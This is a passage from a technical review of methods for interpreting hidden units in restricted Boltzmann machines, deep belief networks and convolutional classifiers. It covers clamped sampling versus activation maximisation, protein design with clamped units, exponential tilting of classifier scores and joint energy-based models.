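They also tested whether each optimised picture was specific to its unit. They fed every unit's picture back into the network and recorded how strongly all the units responded, after adjusting for units that respond to almost anything. The strongest responses mostly came from the units they had made the pictures for. The test was useful because the search maximises one unit's response without limiting the others. Nguyen and colleagues point out that in an image classifier, maximising the output for "hartebeest" may also strongly activate the output for "impala", a similar-looking antelope, sometimes more than the intended one. Erhan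 and colleagues did not run this test on clamped samples, although they could easily have passed each unit's samples up through the network to see which units they activated more than unclamped samples did.

The researchers concluded that the two methods complement each other. Clamping gives us images whose common features we have to identify, while activation maximisation gives us a pattern and leaves us to work out which images contain it. They also suggested that the patterns found by maximisation may describe the unit more accurately, because a clamped sample also reflects all the other units involved in generating it.

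### When maximising and sampling should agree

Erhan and colleagues argued that clamped sampling and activation maximisation should give the same picture under certain conditions. Suppose that whenever unit h is on, the network always generates the same image, x⁺. The mean of the clamped samples is then x⁺. By Bayes' rule, p(h = 1 | x) is proportional to p(x | h = 1) / p(x). Since p(x | h = 1) is zero for every image except x⁺, the unit can only be on for x⁺, so an input that maximises its activation must also be x⁺. They added that, more generally, the two methods should give very similar results if p(x | h = 1) is sufficiently concentrated around x⁺ compared with p(x).

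The extreme case can't occur exactly in an RBM, because the logistic function never reaches zero and every image has some chance of turning the unit on. In the general case, the words "compared with p(x)" are essential. It isn't enough for nearly all the clamped samples to be alike. Suppose a network generates only three different images, and out of 1,000 draws we get:

| Image | Times generated | Times with the unit on | Share of draws with the unit on | Chance that the image turns the unit on |
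|---|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary 4 | 600 | 480 | 96% | 80% |
| A rare 4 with a long crossbar | 10 | 10 | 2% | 100% |
| A 1 | 390 | 10 | 2% | 3% |

If we clamp the unit on, 96% of the samples are the ordinary 4, and their mean looks almost exactly like it. The methods disagree even though the clamped distribution is highly concentrated, because the one of these images that activates the unit most is the rare 4.

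The results differ because maximisation finds the image with the highest ratio p(x | h = 1) / p(x), which favours what is distinctive of the unit, while sampling draws images in proportion to p(x | h = 1), which favours what is typical when the unit is on. The ordinary 4 is common among clamped samples partly because it is also common without clamping. In the three-pixel network described earlier, the best input of norm 1 for unit A is (0.71, 0.71, 0), which leaves the third pixel blank, whereas clamping A raises that pixel to 0.48 through unit B.

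For real images, the disagreement between maximisation and sampling depends heavily on how pixels are correlated. Suppose the images follow a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution with mean zero and covariance matrix Σ, which records how strongly each pair of pixels varies together. Suppose also that a unit's chance of being on depends only on w · x, where w is the unit's weights and x is the image. The maximising input is proportional to w, while the mean of the images that turn the unit on is proportional to Σw. For example, if two pixels have equal variance and a correlation of 0.8, and the unit has a weight only to the first, maximisation gives a picture proportional to (1, 0) and sampling gives one proportional to (1, 0.8), where the 0.8 comes entirely from the correlation in the data.

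If the pixels are uncorrelated and equally variable, Σw points in the same direction as w and the pictures match. Whitening makes this approximately true, so we expect the methods to agree better on the natural patches than on the digits, where the pixels along a stroke are strongly correlated. This is only a rough prediction, because natural patches are not Gaussian and second-layer units don't depend on a single weighted sum of pixels. Erhan and colleagues printed both kinds of picture for the patches but did not measure how well they matched.

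The experiment also differs from the formula in two ways. For a unit above the first hidden layer, p(h = 1 | x) is too hard to compute exactly, so the search uses the activations from a single upward pass. The search can also end at an input with negative pixels, which has no p(x) to compare with because p(x) is a distribution over images.

We can make the search more like sampling by including p(x). Nguyen and colleagues write the joint probability of an image and a unit's state as p(x) p(h | x). Maximising this product instead of p(h | x) alone gives the single most probable clamped image, which is the ordinary 4 in the table. However, one image would not show the variation among samples.

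### Does each unit have one preferred pattern?

Most of the nine random starts led to roughly the same picture for a given unit and reached similar maximum activations. Erhan and colleagues regarded this as their main finding and found it very surprising. A third-layer unit is a complicated function of the pixels and could easily have had many separate peaks. They considered whether they had been consistently lucky or whether these units really do tend to have a single peak.

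The nine starting images were similar to one another. Each was noise with pixels between 0 and 1, so they all had the same average grey level, and any two had a cosine similarity of about 0.75, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. They differed only in fine random grain, which mostly cancels out when a unit adds up its input over a smooth stroke. The unit therefore received very similar total input from each, so it is not so surprising that they usually led to the same result. Starting from images of a 0, a 4 and a 7 would have been a stronger test.

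Later results with larger networks support this doubt. Nguyen and colleagues report that different random starts often lead to similar images in these networks too, even for units known to respond to quite different things. One unit in an image classifier, for example, responded to both human and lion faces. Agreement between random starts therefore doesn't show that a unit has only one preferred pattern. Researchers have had some success finding the separate patterns by dividing the training images into groups and starting one search from the average of each group.

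Clamping can reveal variety that a single optimised picture does not show. Suppose a unit detects a loop in the upper half of the image. Activation maximisation would give one loop, while clamped samples would include both 8s and 9s. Both results would be correct, because both digits contain that loop. This may explain why some digit units had two kinds of sample but one optimised picture, although Erhan and colleagues do not discuss individual units in enough detail to confirm it.

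Erhan and colleagues nevertheless relied on activation maximisation in their 2010 study, which compared units before and after supervised training. Clamping would have worked only on the networks before that training. The pictures showed that supervised training changed the first layer least and the third layer more. In networks that had received only supervised training, second- and third-layer units were hard to interpret. The study also acknowledged that one image per unit "does not do justice" to a nonlinear feature, because it cannot show all the patterns that activate the unit.

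A partial remedy is to show how far an optimised image can change without losing much activation. *Visualization of optimal stimuli and invariances*, a web page that cites the 2009 study, displays the directions of such change, called invariant directions, beside a unit's best input to show what they add to it. This recovers some variety without a generative model, but it explores only the images around one activation peak, so it would probably miss a second pattern that looks quite different.

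### What went wrong with larger patches

When Erhan and colleagues increased the natural patches from 12 by 12 to 20 by 20 pixels, both methods became much less useful. Activation maximisation no longer converged to a single picture. The clamped samples fell into many different kinds, and their mean was no longer interpretable.

These failures differ in how much information is lost. If a search ends in several places, we can still display every result, as Erhan and colleagues had suggested. When the overall mean is meaningless, we could sort the samples into groups and average each group, but this requires many more samples and a chain that visits all the groups. The user also has to look at a page of pictures for each unit instead of a single picture.

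Erhan and colleagues suspected that the methods had worked on digits and small patches because these are relatively simple to model. The sampling result fits this explanation. A 20-by-20 patch has 400 pixels instead of 144, so a unit that determines one edge leaves far more of the patch for the other units to fill in, and the samples vary more for reasons unrelated to the clamped unit. However, they reported no measurements at intermediate sizes, and a larger network trained on more data might have behaved differently.

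They hoped that convolutional networks would make it possible to apply the same techniques to large images. Activation maximisation turned out to need extra constraints on the search for large images, and *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015) added several because earlier versions had produced less recognisable images. When, without such constraints, Nguyen and colleagues maximised the "bell pepper" output of a classifier trained on photographs, they obtained a pattern of fine noise that no person would recognise, but which the network classified as a bell pepper. Maximisation ignores p(x), so the search does not penalise images that look nothing like photographs. The small networks of 2009 had given recognisable pictures without these constraints.

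## Where has clamping in Boltzmann machines been used since?

The clearest later use of clamped hidden units is in biology, where researchers hold units of an RBM at chosen values to generate protein sequences with particular properties. They usually already know from the weights what the units represent, so they use clamping to design proteins rather than to interpret the units. Erhan and colleagues had hoped that convolutional networks would extend their methods to large images. The convolutional DBN that appeared in the same year made sampling at that size practical, but its inventors did not clamp hidden units.

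### The convolutional deep belief network

*Convolutional Deep Belief Networks for Scalable Unsupervised Learning of Hierarchical Representations* (Lee, Grosse and colleagues, 2009) presents a DBN for images of realistic size, such as 200 by 200 pixels. An ordinary DBN has to learn the same edge detector separately for every position in an image. The convolutional version shares each filter across positions, and each element of its maps is either on or off.

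The network also shrinks each map before passing it upwards. It divides the map into blocks of, say, two by two positions and allows at most one position in each block to be on. If position i receives a total input of Iᵢ, it comes on with probability

p(i on) = e^(Iᵢ) / (1 + Σⱼ e^(Iⱼ))

where the sum runs over the block and the 1 stands for the case in which all four positions are off. If every input is 0, for example, each of the five possible states has a probability of 0.2. The next layer receives only whether anything in the block is on. Without this shrinking, interpreting a 200-by-200 image with three layers took about 10 times as long, and without shared weights it took more than 100 times as long.

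All the connections run both ways, whereas in the DBNs described so far only those between the top two layers do. The higher layers can therefore influence the lower ones while the network interprets an image. Lee and colleagues tested this with photographs of faces whose left half they had set to zero. They held the image fixed, including the blank half, and ran 20 iterations of Gibbs sampling on the hidden layers. The second-layer units barely responded on the blank side after a single upward pass, but they did respond there after sampling, because the third layer had detected a face and made its missing parts more probable. Lee, Grosse and colleagues (2011), in *Unsupervised Learning of Hierarchical Representations with Convolutional Deep Belief Networks*, called this a proof of concept and accepted that specialised programs might complete faces better.

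In this experiment the clamped units were the pixels. The researchers pictured individual second-layer units as weighted sums of first-layer filters, as Lee and Ng had done in 2008. They also measured how well each unit's activation distinguished faces from cars and motorbikes, on a scale where 1 is perfect. In a network trained on faces, the average score was 0.39 in the first layer, 0.86 in the second and 0.95 in the third. These scores show that the deeper units are specific to faces, but they don't show which part of a face each unit detects.

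To clamp a hidden unit in this network, we would have to decide which positions of its map to hold on. We can't turn on the whole map, since only one position per block may be on. Even turning on one position in every two-by-two block would activate a quarter of the map, at least 50 times the average that Lee and colleagues aimed for when they trained on natural scenes. The obvious alternative, holding a single position on, would affect only one small region of a large image, and the other units would determine the rest. This is probably what had already made clamped samples hard to interpret on 20-by-20 patches. Convolution reduces the computation needed to draw the samples, but it doesn't make them any less varied.

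### Reading hidden units in protein families

A protein is a chain of amino acids, of which there are 20 kinds. Biologists group related proteins from different organisms into families and line up their sequences so that corresponding positions, called sites, fall in the same column. Tubiana, Cocco and Monasson (2019), in *Learning protein constitutive motifs from sequence data*, trained RBMs on 20 families. Each visible unit stands for one site and takes one of 21 values, the 20 amino acids or a gap. The hidden units take real values, positive or negative, and the probability of amino acid a at site i is

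p(vᵢ = a | h) ∝ exp(gᵢ(a) + Σⱼ hⱼwᵢⱼ(a))

where gᵢ(a) is the bias for that amino acid at that site and wᵢⱼ(a) is its weight to hidden unit j.

Some of these models are very small. The one for the WW domain, a protein segment that binds to other proteins, has 31 sites and 100 hidden units. The one for the Kunitz domain, which blocks certain protein-cutting enzymes, has 53 sites and 100 hidden units. Long chains take little compute in models this small, but they may still mix poorly.

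Since there is only one hidden layer, we can read each hidden unit's weights to the sites directly. Tubiana and colleagues drew these weights as letters. Letters above a line show amino acids that raise the unit's input, and letters below it show those that lower it. The weights of one Kunitz unit are concentrated on sites 11 and 35, which touch in the folded protein. A chemical bond joins these sites in most natural sequences, and the unit's input separates those sequences from a minority that lack the bond, which come mostly from nematode worms.

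Two WW units together divide the natural sequences into three groups. When Tubiana and colleagues added sequences whose binding partners were known from laboratory experiments, the groups matched the standard classification of binding types. Published results from mutation experiments were also consistent with the units. For example, replacing the amino acid at site 19 can change a domain's binding type in the direction predicted by one unit's weights. These comparisons with experiments are much stronger evidence about a unit than a picture that looks reasonable, and they did not require clamping.

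They chose the units they discuss in detail partly because these had few large weights and agreed with the literature, and they say the biological meaning of some other features remains unclear. They also used a stronger penalty on the weights than the one that gave the best fit to unseen sequences. This made the fit slightly worse, but each unit then affected only a limited number of sites, which makes it much easier to tell what a clamp has changed.

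### Generating proteins with chosen units held fixed

To generate WW domain sequences, Tubiana and colleagues clamped the two hidden units related to binding and sampled everything else. They chose values where the units' distributions peak across natural sequences, so the clamp stayed within the units' normal range. Three combinations of values gave sequences in the three natural groups. By itself this is weak evidence that the sequences would bind as intended, because holding a unit at a high value directly favours sequences that match its weights.

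They also tried a combination not found in natural sequences, which required holding one of the units at three times its usual value. To see how strong such a clamp is, suppose two amino acids are equally likely at some site when a unit is at 0, and the unit's weights to them are 1 and −1. Holding the unit at 2 makes the first amino acid e⁴, or about 55, times as likely as the second. Holding it at 6 makes it about 163,000 times as likely. The resulting WW sequences did not resemble any natural ones, and nobody knows what they would bind to.

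For the Kunitz domain, they combined the missing bond, which occurs only in some nematode sequences, with a pattern from a protein called bikunin, which occurs only in vertebrates. No natural sequence has both features, but the generated ones did. The RBM assigned them probabilities similar to those of natural sequences, and a simpler model based only on pairs of sites also gave them high probabilities. However, the simpler model was trained on the same natural sequences, so this is not an independent test.

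The Kunitz example also shows why designers may want the other units to respond to the clamp. Some natural sequences without the bond strongly activate another hidden unit, whose weights favour opposite electric charges at nearby sites. These charges appear to hold the structure together in place of the bond. If we clamp the first unit at its "no bond" value and sample the rest, the second unit will probably be active more often and add its charges to the samples. Someone interpreting the first unit could easily attribute these charges to it by mistake, but they help a designer, because a sequence with neither the bond nor a replacement might not fold.

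### Testing the generated sequences

Tubiana and colleagues tested their method on lattice proteins, simplified chains of 27 amino acids that fold inside a 3×3×3 cube. There are only 103,406 possible structures, so a computer can calculate exactly how likely a sequence is to fold into a given one. They trained an RBM on sequences that fold into one chosen structure with a probability above 0.99. When they clamped two hidden units, the generated sequences had folding probabilities comparable to those of the training data. Clamping also let them combine features that never occurred together in the training data.

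*Learning Compositional Representations of Interacting Systems with Restricted Boltzmann Machines* (2019) describes the same kind of test with a single clamped unit. The unit's weights involve five sites, and changing the sign of its clamped value reverses the charges at those sites. The sequences the model generated differed from the closest training sequence at about 40% of sites and still had a high probability of folding correctly, so the model was not just copying its training data.

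A similar unit in the model that Tubiana and colleagues trained favours charges of the same sign at sites 1 and 26, although these sites are far apart in the target structure. It does so because the sites are neighbours in a competing structure, and the repulsion between like charges makes that structure less likely. Clamped samples would show that the two charges match, but we need to know about the competing structure to understand why.

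No such calculation is possible for real proteins, and Tubiana and colleagues say their designs still need experimental validation. Laboratory data are available for aptamers, short strands of DNA or RNA that bind to a particular target. Di Gioacchino, Procyk and colleagues (2022), in *Generative and interpretable machine learning for aptamer design*, trained RBMs on sequences from experiments that select for binding to thrombin, a blood-clotting protein. The RBMs' scores for sequences were related to the fitness estimated from the experiments. Each score depends on all the hidden units, so this result supports the model as a whole, not the interpretation of any one unit.

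*Designing molecular RNA switches with Restricted Boltzmann machines* (Fernandez-de-Cossio-Diaz, Hardouin and colleagues, 2025) also used RBMs to design RNA, specifically the part of a riboswitch that changes shape when it binds a small molecule. Testing a single hidden unit in the laboratory would require making sequences with the unit clamped at two different values and measuring whether the property it supposedly controls differs between the two sets.

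### Training one unit to control a property

Clamping is most useful when a single unit controls the property of interest, but often no unit does. Fernandez-de-Cossio-Diaz, Cocco and Monasson (2022), in *Disentangling representations in Restricted Boltzmann Machines without adversaries*, trained ordinary RBMs on faces, the digits 0 and 1, a protein family and simulated magnets. In all four cases, simple classifiers could predict a label, such as smiling or not smiling, quite accurately from the inputs to the hidden units. But the information was spread over many units, and manipulating the few most strongly correlated with the label was not enough to determine the label of the samples. So a network may represent a property well even if clamping one unit doesn't change it.

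Their solution was to constrain the weights during training. For a label with two values, let qᵢ be the covariance between the label and pixel i, which is proportional to the difference between the two classes' average values at that pixel. Every hidden unit except one has to satisfy

Σᵢ qᵢwᵢ = 0

Suppose the average images of the two classes differ by the same amount at two pixels and are identical everywhere else. A constrained unit's average input must be the same for both classes, so its weights to those pixels may be 1 and −1, but not 1 and 1. Only the remaining unit can capture the average difference, and it comes to represent the label.

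They applied this to celebrity faces, reduced to 64 by 64 black or white pixels, with glasses as the label in one network and smiling in another. They held the unconstrained unit at one value, then flipped it halfway through the run. The faces changed to match the new value, but most other features stayed the same at first. These early images show the effect of something close to an intervention, since the other hidden units have had little time to respond. As the chain continues, the rest of the face can change too.

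For the magnets, the correct answer was known. The simulated magnet is a grid of spins that each point up or down and tend to align with their neighbours. The label is the direction in which most of them point. The unconstrained unit learned nearly equal weights to all the spins, so it controlled the overall direction, while the other units captured local patterns. The network also reproduced measurable quantities such as the magnet's heat capacity. However, the constraint does not remove all information about the label from the other units. Even when the researchers constrained every unit and matched the two classes' covariances as well as their averages, classifiers could still predict the direction better than chance at low temperatures.

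A unit of this kind could also help with slow mixing. Fernandez-de-Cossio-Diaz and colleagues found, as Roussel and colleagues had, that chains almost never switch digit in an ordinary RBM trained on 0s and 1s. If one unit determines the digit, we can run one chain with the unit off and another with it on, so neither has to switch. But we can't learn from these two runs how common each digit is in the model, because the clamp fixes the digit in each run.

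This method requires labels, and the experimenter decides in advance what the unit will mean. It is therefore closer to the clamped digit labels of 2006 than to the 2009 experiments, and it can't reveal a feature that nobody has thought to label. *Computational design of novel Cas9 PAM-interacting domains using evolution-based modelling* also builds known information into an RBM, namely the DNA patterns that each protein recognises, and reports that this improved the generated sequences.

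### Deep belief networks as models of perception

Some psychologists use DBNs to model how the brain generates activity without sensory input. *Investigating the intrinsic top-down dynamics of deep generative models* (Testolin and Zorzi, 2025) connects image generation in these networks with the theory that spontaneous brain activity at rest comes from a generative model running independently of perception and action. Testolin and Zorzi trained all the layers of their DBNs together on handwritten digits and faces, and examined how many different kinds of image a chain visits.

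They started some chains from "chimera states", which combine high-level features of several kinds of image, and found that this made the generated images more diverse. *Generative dynamics of energy-based neural networks* (2023) reports a similar experiment with an RBM trained on MNIST. Chains started from hidden states that mixed features of different digits visited more digits than chains started from states derived from a single label, but no single run visited all ten.

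The chain is free to leave a chimera state, so a chimera state is not a clamp. If the chains mixed well, every sufficiently long run would visit all ten digits, wherever it started. The results differed with the starting state, which suggests that these chains mixed slowly relative to the length of the runs. Slow mixing would be a serious problem for someone interpreting a clamped unit. Brain researchers, however, study the order and variety of the states, and the 2023 study concludes that a standard RBM does not reproduce the continuous, varied activity seen in biological brains.

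## How can a convolutional classifier be sampled when it generates nothing?

A classifier doesn't define a distribution over images, so we have to supply one before we can sample images for a unit. *Generative Modeling of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Dai, Lu and Wu, 2014) starts with a distribution of random noise and makes each image more probable the more strongly it activates the unit. Other units in the same layer don't affect these samples, so the unit's contribution is easier to identify than in a DBN. But the noise distribution doesn't favour natural-looking images. Later researchers trained classifiers whose scores also define a distribution over realistic images.

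### What a classifier leaves undetermined

Unlike a hidden unit in an RBM, a unit in a classifier has no random state that we could hold at 1. Its activation is a fixed function of the image, f(x). We could require f(x) to have a particular value, but an enormous number of images would qualify, and we could sample them only if we knew how probable each one is.

Training doesn't settle this. If f(x, y) is the classifier's score for category y, the network assigns that category the probability

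p(y | x) = exp(f(x, y)) / Σₖ exp(f(x, k))

Dai and colleagues point out that adding the same quantity g(x) to every score leaves these probabilities unchanged. Suppose g(x) is five times the average brightness of the image. The altered network classifies every image as before, but bright images now get higher scores for every category. A high score for "starfish" may therefore partly reflect something unrelated to starfish that raises all the scores.

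### Tilting noise towards a unit

Dai and colleagues define the missing distribution as

p(x) = exp(f(x)) q(x) / Z

where f(x) is the score of the unit under study, q is a reference distribution that we choose, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Statisticians call this exponential tilting. If two images are equally probable under q and the unit's score is 1 higher for the first, the first becomes e, or about 2.7, times as probable as the second. With a difference of 5, it becomes 148 times as probable.

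They chose Gaussian white noise for q, in which each pixel varies independently around zero with standard deviation σ. It is easy to sample from, and *A Theory of Generative ConvNet* (2016) gives a further reason for the choice. Of all distributions with a given variance per pixel, white noise has the highest entropy, so it assumes the least about how images are structured.

A first-layer unit shows what the tilt does. If f(x) = w · x, then

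w · x − |x|²/(2σ²) = −|x − σ²w|²/(2σ²) + constant

so the samples follow a Gaussian with the same noise as before, centred on σ²w instead of zero. Their average is the unit's weight picture, rescaled. For example, let σ be 10 and let w have norm 0.3. In plain noise, the unit's score averages 0 with a standard deviation of 3. In the tilted distribution it averages 9, still with a standard deviation of 3, and about 95% of samples score between 3 and 15. The tilt favours high activation but doesn't fix it.

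In this example, the pattern is much weaker than the noise. On a 28-by-28 image, the pattern σ²w has a norm of 30 and the noise has a norm of about 280, so we would have to average about 100 samples to reduce the noise to the strength of the pattern.

The same rule applies to deeper units, but separately in different regions of image space. Many convolutional networks use rectified units, which output their total input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Within each region, the same units stay on, so a deep unit's score is a linear function of the pixels. *A Theory of Generative ConvNet* shows that tilting Gaussian noise with such a score gives a distribution made of Gaussian pieces, one per region. Each piece is centred at σ² times the gradient of the score in its region, though this centre may lie outside the region.

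### How the tilt compares with a clamp

Clamping a unit in an RBM is also a form of exponential tilting. For unit i of the first hidden layer, summing the energy formula over the other hidden units gives

p(x | hᵢ = 1) ∝ exp(fᵢ(x)) p(x | hᵢ = 0)

where fᵢ(x) is the unit's total input plus its bias. The reference here is the RBM's own distribution with the unit off. The clamp fixes the unit's state at 1, but the total input still varies from sample to sample, just as the score does in a tilted classifier.

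The two methods therefore differ mainly in the reference. The RBM's reference contains everything the other hidden units have learned, so Erhan and colleagues obtained whole digits even for units that seemed to detect only parts of them. When the reference is noise, the other units have no influence. In the three-pixel network, for example, clamping unit A raised the third pixel through unit B, but tilting noise by A's input would leave that pixel unchanged. Any pattern that recurs in Dai and colleagues' samples must come from the unit itself and the layers that feed into it.

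However, the strength of the tilt depends on the scale of f, which is partly arbitrary for a hidden unit. In a network of rectified units, we can multiply a unit's incoming weights and bias by 10 and divide its outgoing weights by 10 without changing any label the network assigns. In the first-layer example, this would move the average score from 3 standard deviations above its value in noise to 30. To compare units fairly, we would have to use exp(λf(x)) and choose λ separately for each unit, but Dai and colleagues' formula has no such factor.

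### The smallest change to the reference

Lu, Zhu and Wu (2015), in *Learning FRAME Models Using CNN Filters*, give a more principled reason for tilting. Suppose we want the unit's score to average c and otherwise want to change q as little as possible. We can measure the change by the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

KL(p‖q) = E_p[log p(x) − log q(x)]

which is zero if p and q are the same and positive otherwise. Let p_λ be the tilted distribution exp(λf(x)) q(x) / Z(λ), with λ chosen so that the score averages c. For any other distribution p with the same average score,

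KL(p‖q) = KL(p‖p_λ) + λc − log Z(λ)

The last two terms are the same for every such p, and the first reaches its minimum, zero, when p is p_λ. So among the distributions with the required average score, the tilted distribution is closest to q, and it adds only the structure needed to meet that requirement.

If we look for the single most probable image instead of drawing samples, we maximise

f(x) − |x|²/(2σ²)

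which is activation maximisation with a penalty on the size of the image instead of a fixed norm. For the first-layer unit, the result is σ²w, the weight picture without the noise.

### One step of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo

Gibbs sampling works well in an RBM because the pixels are independent once the hidden units have values. A deep classifier offers no such shortcut, since changing one pixel can change the effect of every other pixel on the unit. Dai and colleagues used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which changes all the pixels together and uses the gradient of the score to choose the direction. Taking the negative logarithm of exp(f(x)) q(x) and dropping the constants gives an energy,

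U(x) = −f(x) + |x|²/(2σ²)

The algorithm treats the image as the position of a particle with mass m that moves over this energy surface. One iteration has three parts:

1. Draw a random momentum φ for every pixel from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance m.
2. Let the particle move for a fixed number of small steps of size ε. Each step, called a leapfrog step, consists of φ ← φ − (ε/2) ∂U/∂x, then x ← x + εφ/m, then the first update again at the new position. The gradient is ∂U/∂x = −∂f/∂x + x/σ².
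3. Compute the total energy, U(x) + |φ|²/(2m), before and after the move. If it has not risen, accept the new image. If it has risen by d, accept the image with probability e⁻ᵈ, and otherwise keep the old one.

In the gradient, the term −∂f/∂x pushes the image towards whatever activates the unit, and x/σ² pulls every pixel back towards zero. If we simulated the motion exactly, the total energy would not change and we would accept every proposal. Because the steps have a finite size, small errors build up, and the accept-or-reject test corrects for them. For example, if the energy has risen by 0.5, we accept the move 61% of the time.

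Computing ∂f/∂x takes one forward and one backward pass through the network, as in activation maximisation. The momentum lets the image move some distance in one direction before the next random draw, which is faster than taking each small step in a new random direction. But the chain can still mix slowly, as in an RBM, if two quite different patterns activate the unit.

### What Dai and colleagues sampled

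They began with LeNet, a small convolutional network for classifying digits, and sampled images for the ten units in its last layer, one per digit. The chains started from Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 10, as in the reference, and ran for 300 iterations of 100 leapfrog steps each.

Dai and colleagues ran their larger test on AlexNet, a network trained to classify ImageNet photographs. They sampled units in all five of its convolutional layers and in its last layer, whose units stand for categories such as "starfish". To study a convolutional unit, they removed the layers above it and made the image just large enough for the unit to have a single activation. They therefore did not have to decide which positions of a map to keep switched on, as we would with the convolutional DBN.

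The sampler ran for 100 iterations for convolutional units and 500 for last-layer units, with 50 leapfrog steps per iteration. On a desktop computer with one graphics card, a sample took about 0.5 minutes for a first-layer unit and 12 minutes for a last-layer unit. At that speed, one sample for each of AlexNet's 1,000 categories would take more than eight days.

Dai and colleagues describe the resulting images as "meaningful and varied", which they judged by eye. They did not test whether people could name the category from the samples or whether a second classifier would assign the same label.

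The reported settings also suggest that the last-layer images are not fair draws from the stated distribution. These chains started with every pixel at zero. With a step size of 0.000003, 50 steps and a mass of 0.00001, the random momentum moves a pixel by only about 0.05 per iteration. Over 500 iterations, this random movement takes a pixel about 1.1 from zero, whereas the reference has a standard deviation of 10. The unit's push can act in the same direction at every iteration, so its pattern can build up long before the noise reaches full strength. The images are therefore probably much cleaner than true samples, and closer to the output of activation maximisation.

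### What the noise reference costs

If a classifier's score doesn't depend on some property of the image, the samples have that property only as often as noise does. For example, a unit might detect a starfish by the texture of its skin alone. The samples would then contain patches of that texture with no particular number of arms, no outline and no seabed behind them. They would accurately show what the unit responds to, but a person might not recognise them as a starfish.

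The score may also be high for images that contain nothing recognisable, like the noise that a classifier labelled a bell pepper, and a noise reference does nothing to exclude them. Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019), in *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model*, got a similar result when they started from noise and changed the pixels until an ordinary classifier gave the label "car" a probability above 0.9. This doesn't contradict the result of Dai and colleagues, who used a different network and sampled according to the label's score instead of maximising its probability.

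We could choose a reference made of natural images. Dai and colleagues did this to pre-train classifiers, using the collection of training images as q and weighting each image in proportion to exp(f(x)). If we sampled with these weights, every result would be a real photograph. But we would mostly select the images that activate the unit most, and we would again have to guess whether the unit responds to the bird or to the branch.

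### Learning new units by sampling

Lu and colleagues used the same kind of distribution to create units instead of interpreting existing ones. They built on FRAME (Filters, Random field, And Maximum Entropy), a model that Zhu and Wu had helped develop in the 1990s for textures such as foliage or brick. The original model used simple filters that detect edges and blobs. Lu and colleagues replaced these with filters from VGG, a convolutional network already trained to classify photographs:

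p(x) = exp(Σₖ,ₛ wₖₛ Fₖₛ(x)) q(x) / Z

Here Fₖₛ(x) is the activation of filter k at position s, q is again Gaussian noise, and the weights w are learned. The sum in the exponent is what a unit in the next layer would compute before adding its bias and rectifying, so each trained model amounts to a new unit.

Training compares real images with samples. In each round, the program draws images from the current model, records how strongly each filter responds at each position, and changes the weights by

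wₖₛ ← wₖₛ + γ (average response to real images − average response to samples)

where γ is the learning rate. If a filter responds more strongly to the real images, its weight goes up and later samples contain more of its pattern. Training stops changing the weights once the averages match.

For each kind of object, Lu and colleagues used only about 10 training images, in which the objects were aligned. They ran 16 chains side by side, with 100 sampling steps between weight updates, and each chain continued from its previous image. The sampler was Langevin dynamics,

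x ← x − (ε²/2) ∂U/∂x + εz

where z is fresh Gaussian noise. This is Hamiltonian Monte Carlo with one leapfrog step per iteration and a mass of 1, but without the accept-or-reject test.

The printed samples show recognisable objects. Lu and colleagues call them realistic but, again, did not measure this. A second version of the model, whose weights are the same at every position, learned textures from a single image. When they trained a model on a mixture of two kinds of object, it generated hybrids. They also learned layers of 10 or 20 new filters from images whose contents were not aligned.

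These results show that samples can be realistic even with a noise reference, if the score itself contains enough structure. The new units had that structure because training repeatedly compared their samples with real images and corrected the differences. AlexNet's training compared only labels, so it never corrected the samples its units would produce.

### Training a classifier to generate

Grathwohl and colleagues applied this kind of correction to an entire classifier. They used its ordinary category scores to define a joint distribution over images and labels,

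p(x, y) = exp(f(x, y)) / Z

and obtained the distribution over images by adding up the labels:

p(x) = Σ_y exp(f(x, y)) / Z

A joint energy-based model (JEM) uses the same formula for p(y | x) as any classifier, but it is also trained to fit p(x). Adding g(x) to every score changes p(x) but not p(y | x), so fitting p(x) determines the part of the scores that classification leaves open. JEM has no separate noise reference.

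The training objective adds log p(x) to the usual classification objective. To increase log p(x), training raises the scores of real images and lowers those of images sampled from the model. Starting every chain from noise would be too slow, so Grathwohl and colleagues kept a store of 10,000 earlier samples. They drew starting images from it, replaced 5% of them with fresh noise, and ran 20 Langevin steps before each weight update.

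They trained the model on CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs of ten kinds of object. It classified 92.9% of test images correctly, compared with 95.8% for an ordinary classifier of similar design. They measured image quality with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images and is lower for better samples. The model scored 38.4, while two dedicated image generators scored about 25. The reported scores come from the 10% of samples that the model labelled most confidently, so they don't describe a typical sample. When they repeated the "car" experiment with this model, parts of cars became visible in the image.

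To draw images of one category from such a model, we can either sample from exp(f(x, y)) with y held fixed, which corresponds to clamping a label, or sample from p(x) and keep the images that the model assigns to that category. Grathwohl and colleagues compared similar options for the samples used in training. Choosing a category first gave more attractive images but reduced accuracy from 92.9% to 91.2%, so they did not fix the category for those samples.

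Their training runs regularly diverged and had to be restarted. Knopov (2026), in *Comparing SGLD and a fixed-noise predictor-corrector adaptation in canonical joint energy-based models*, repeated the experiment and reached almost the same accuracy, 92.88%, but a worse FID of 44.46. All four runs, two with the original sampler and two with a modified one, eventually collapsed. At early checkpoints, both runs with the original sampler gave photographs of house numbers a higher probability than photographs like those in the training set, and one run kept returning to this state later. So p(x) in such a model can be a poor guide to which images are plausible, even when the model classifies accurately.

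*Joint Flow Matching* (2026) also describes the original approach as slow to sample and its images as weaker than those of dedicated generators. According to *Joint Classification and Generation on Tabular Data* (2026), later versions either kept the sampling loop but made training more stable and less computationally demanding, or replaced the loop with a separately trained generator.

Another method came from research on robustness, where adversarial training teaches a classifier to correctly label images with small changes designed to cause mistakes. *Towards Understanding the Generative Capability of Adversarially Robust Classifiers* (2021) found that generating images from such a classifier closely resembles Langevin sampling. Ordinary classifiers trained with random noise added to their data also produced recognisable images, though random noise was less effective than adversarial changes.

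Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Energy-Based Models via Adversarial Training*, combined this idea with JEM and reached photographs of 256 by 256 pixels. They report that their largest model matched a strong dedicated generator on ImageNet. They replaced Langevin sampling with a search that follows the gradient from a starting image without adding noise, so the variety in the results comes from the starting images. Their training objective is more stable, but it teaches the model only which images can occur, not how often they do. We could therefore no longer use the share of samples that show a pattern to estimate how common the pattern is when a unit is active.

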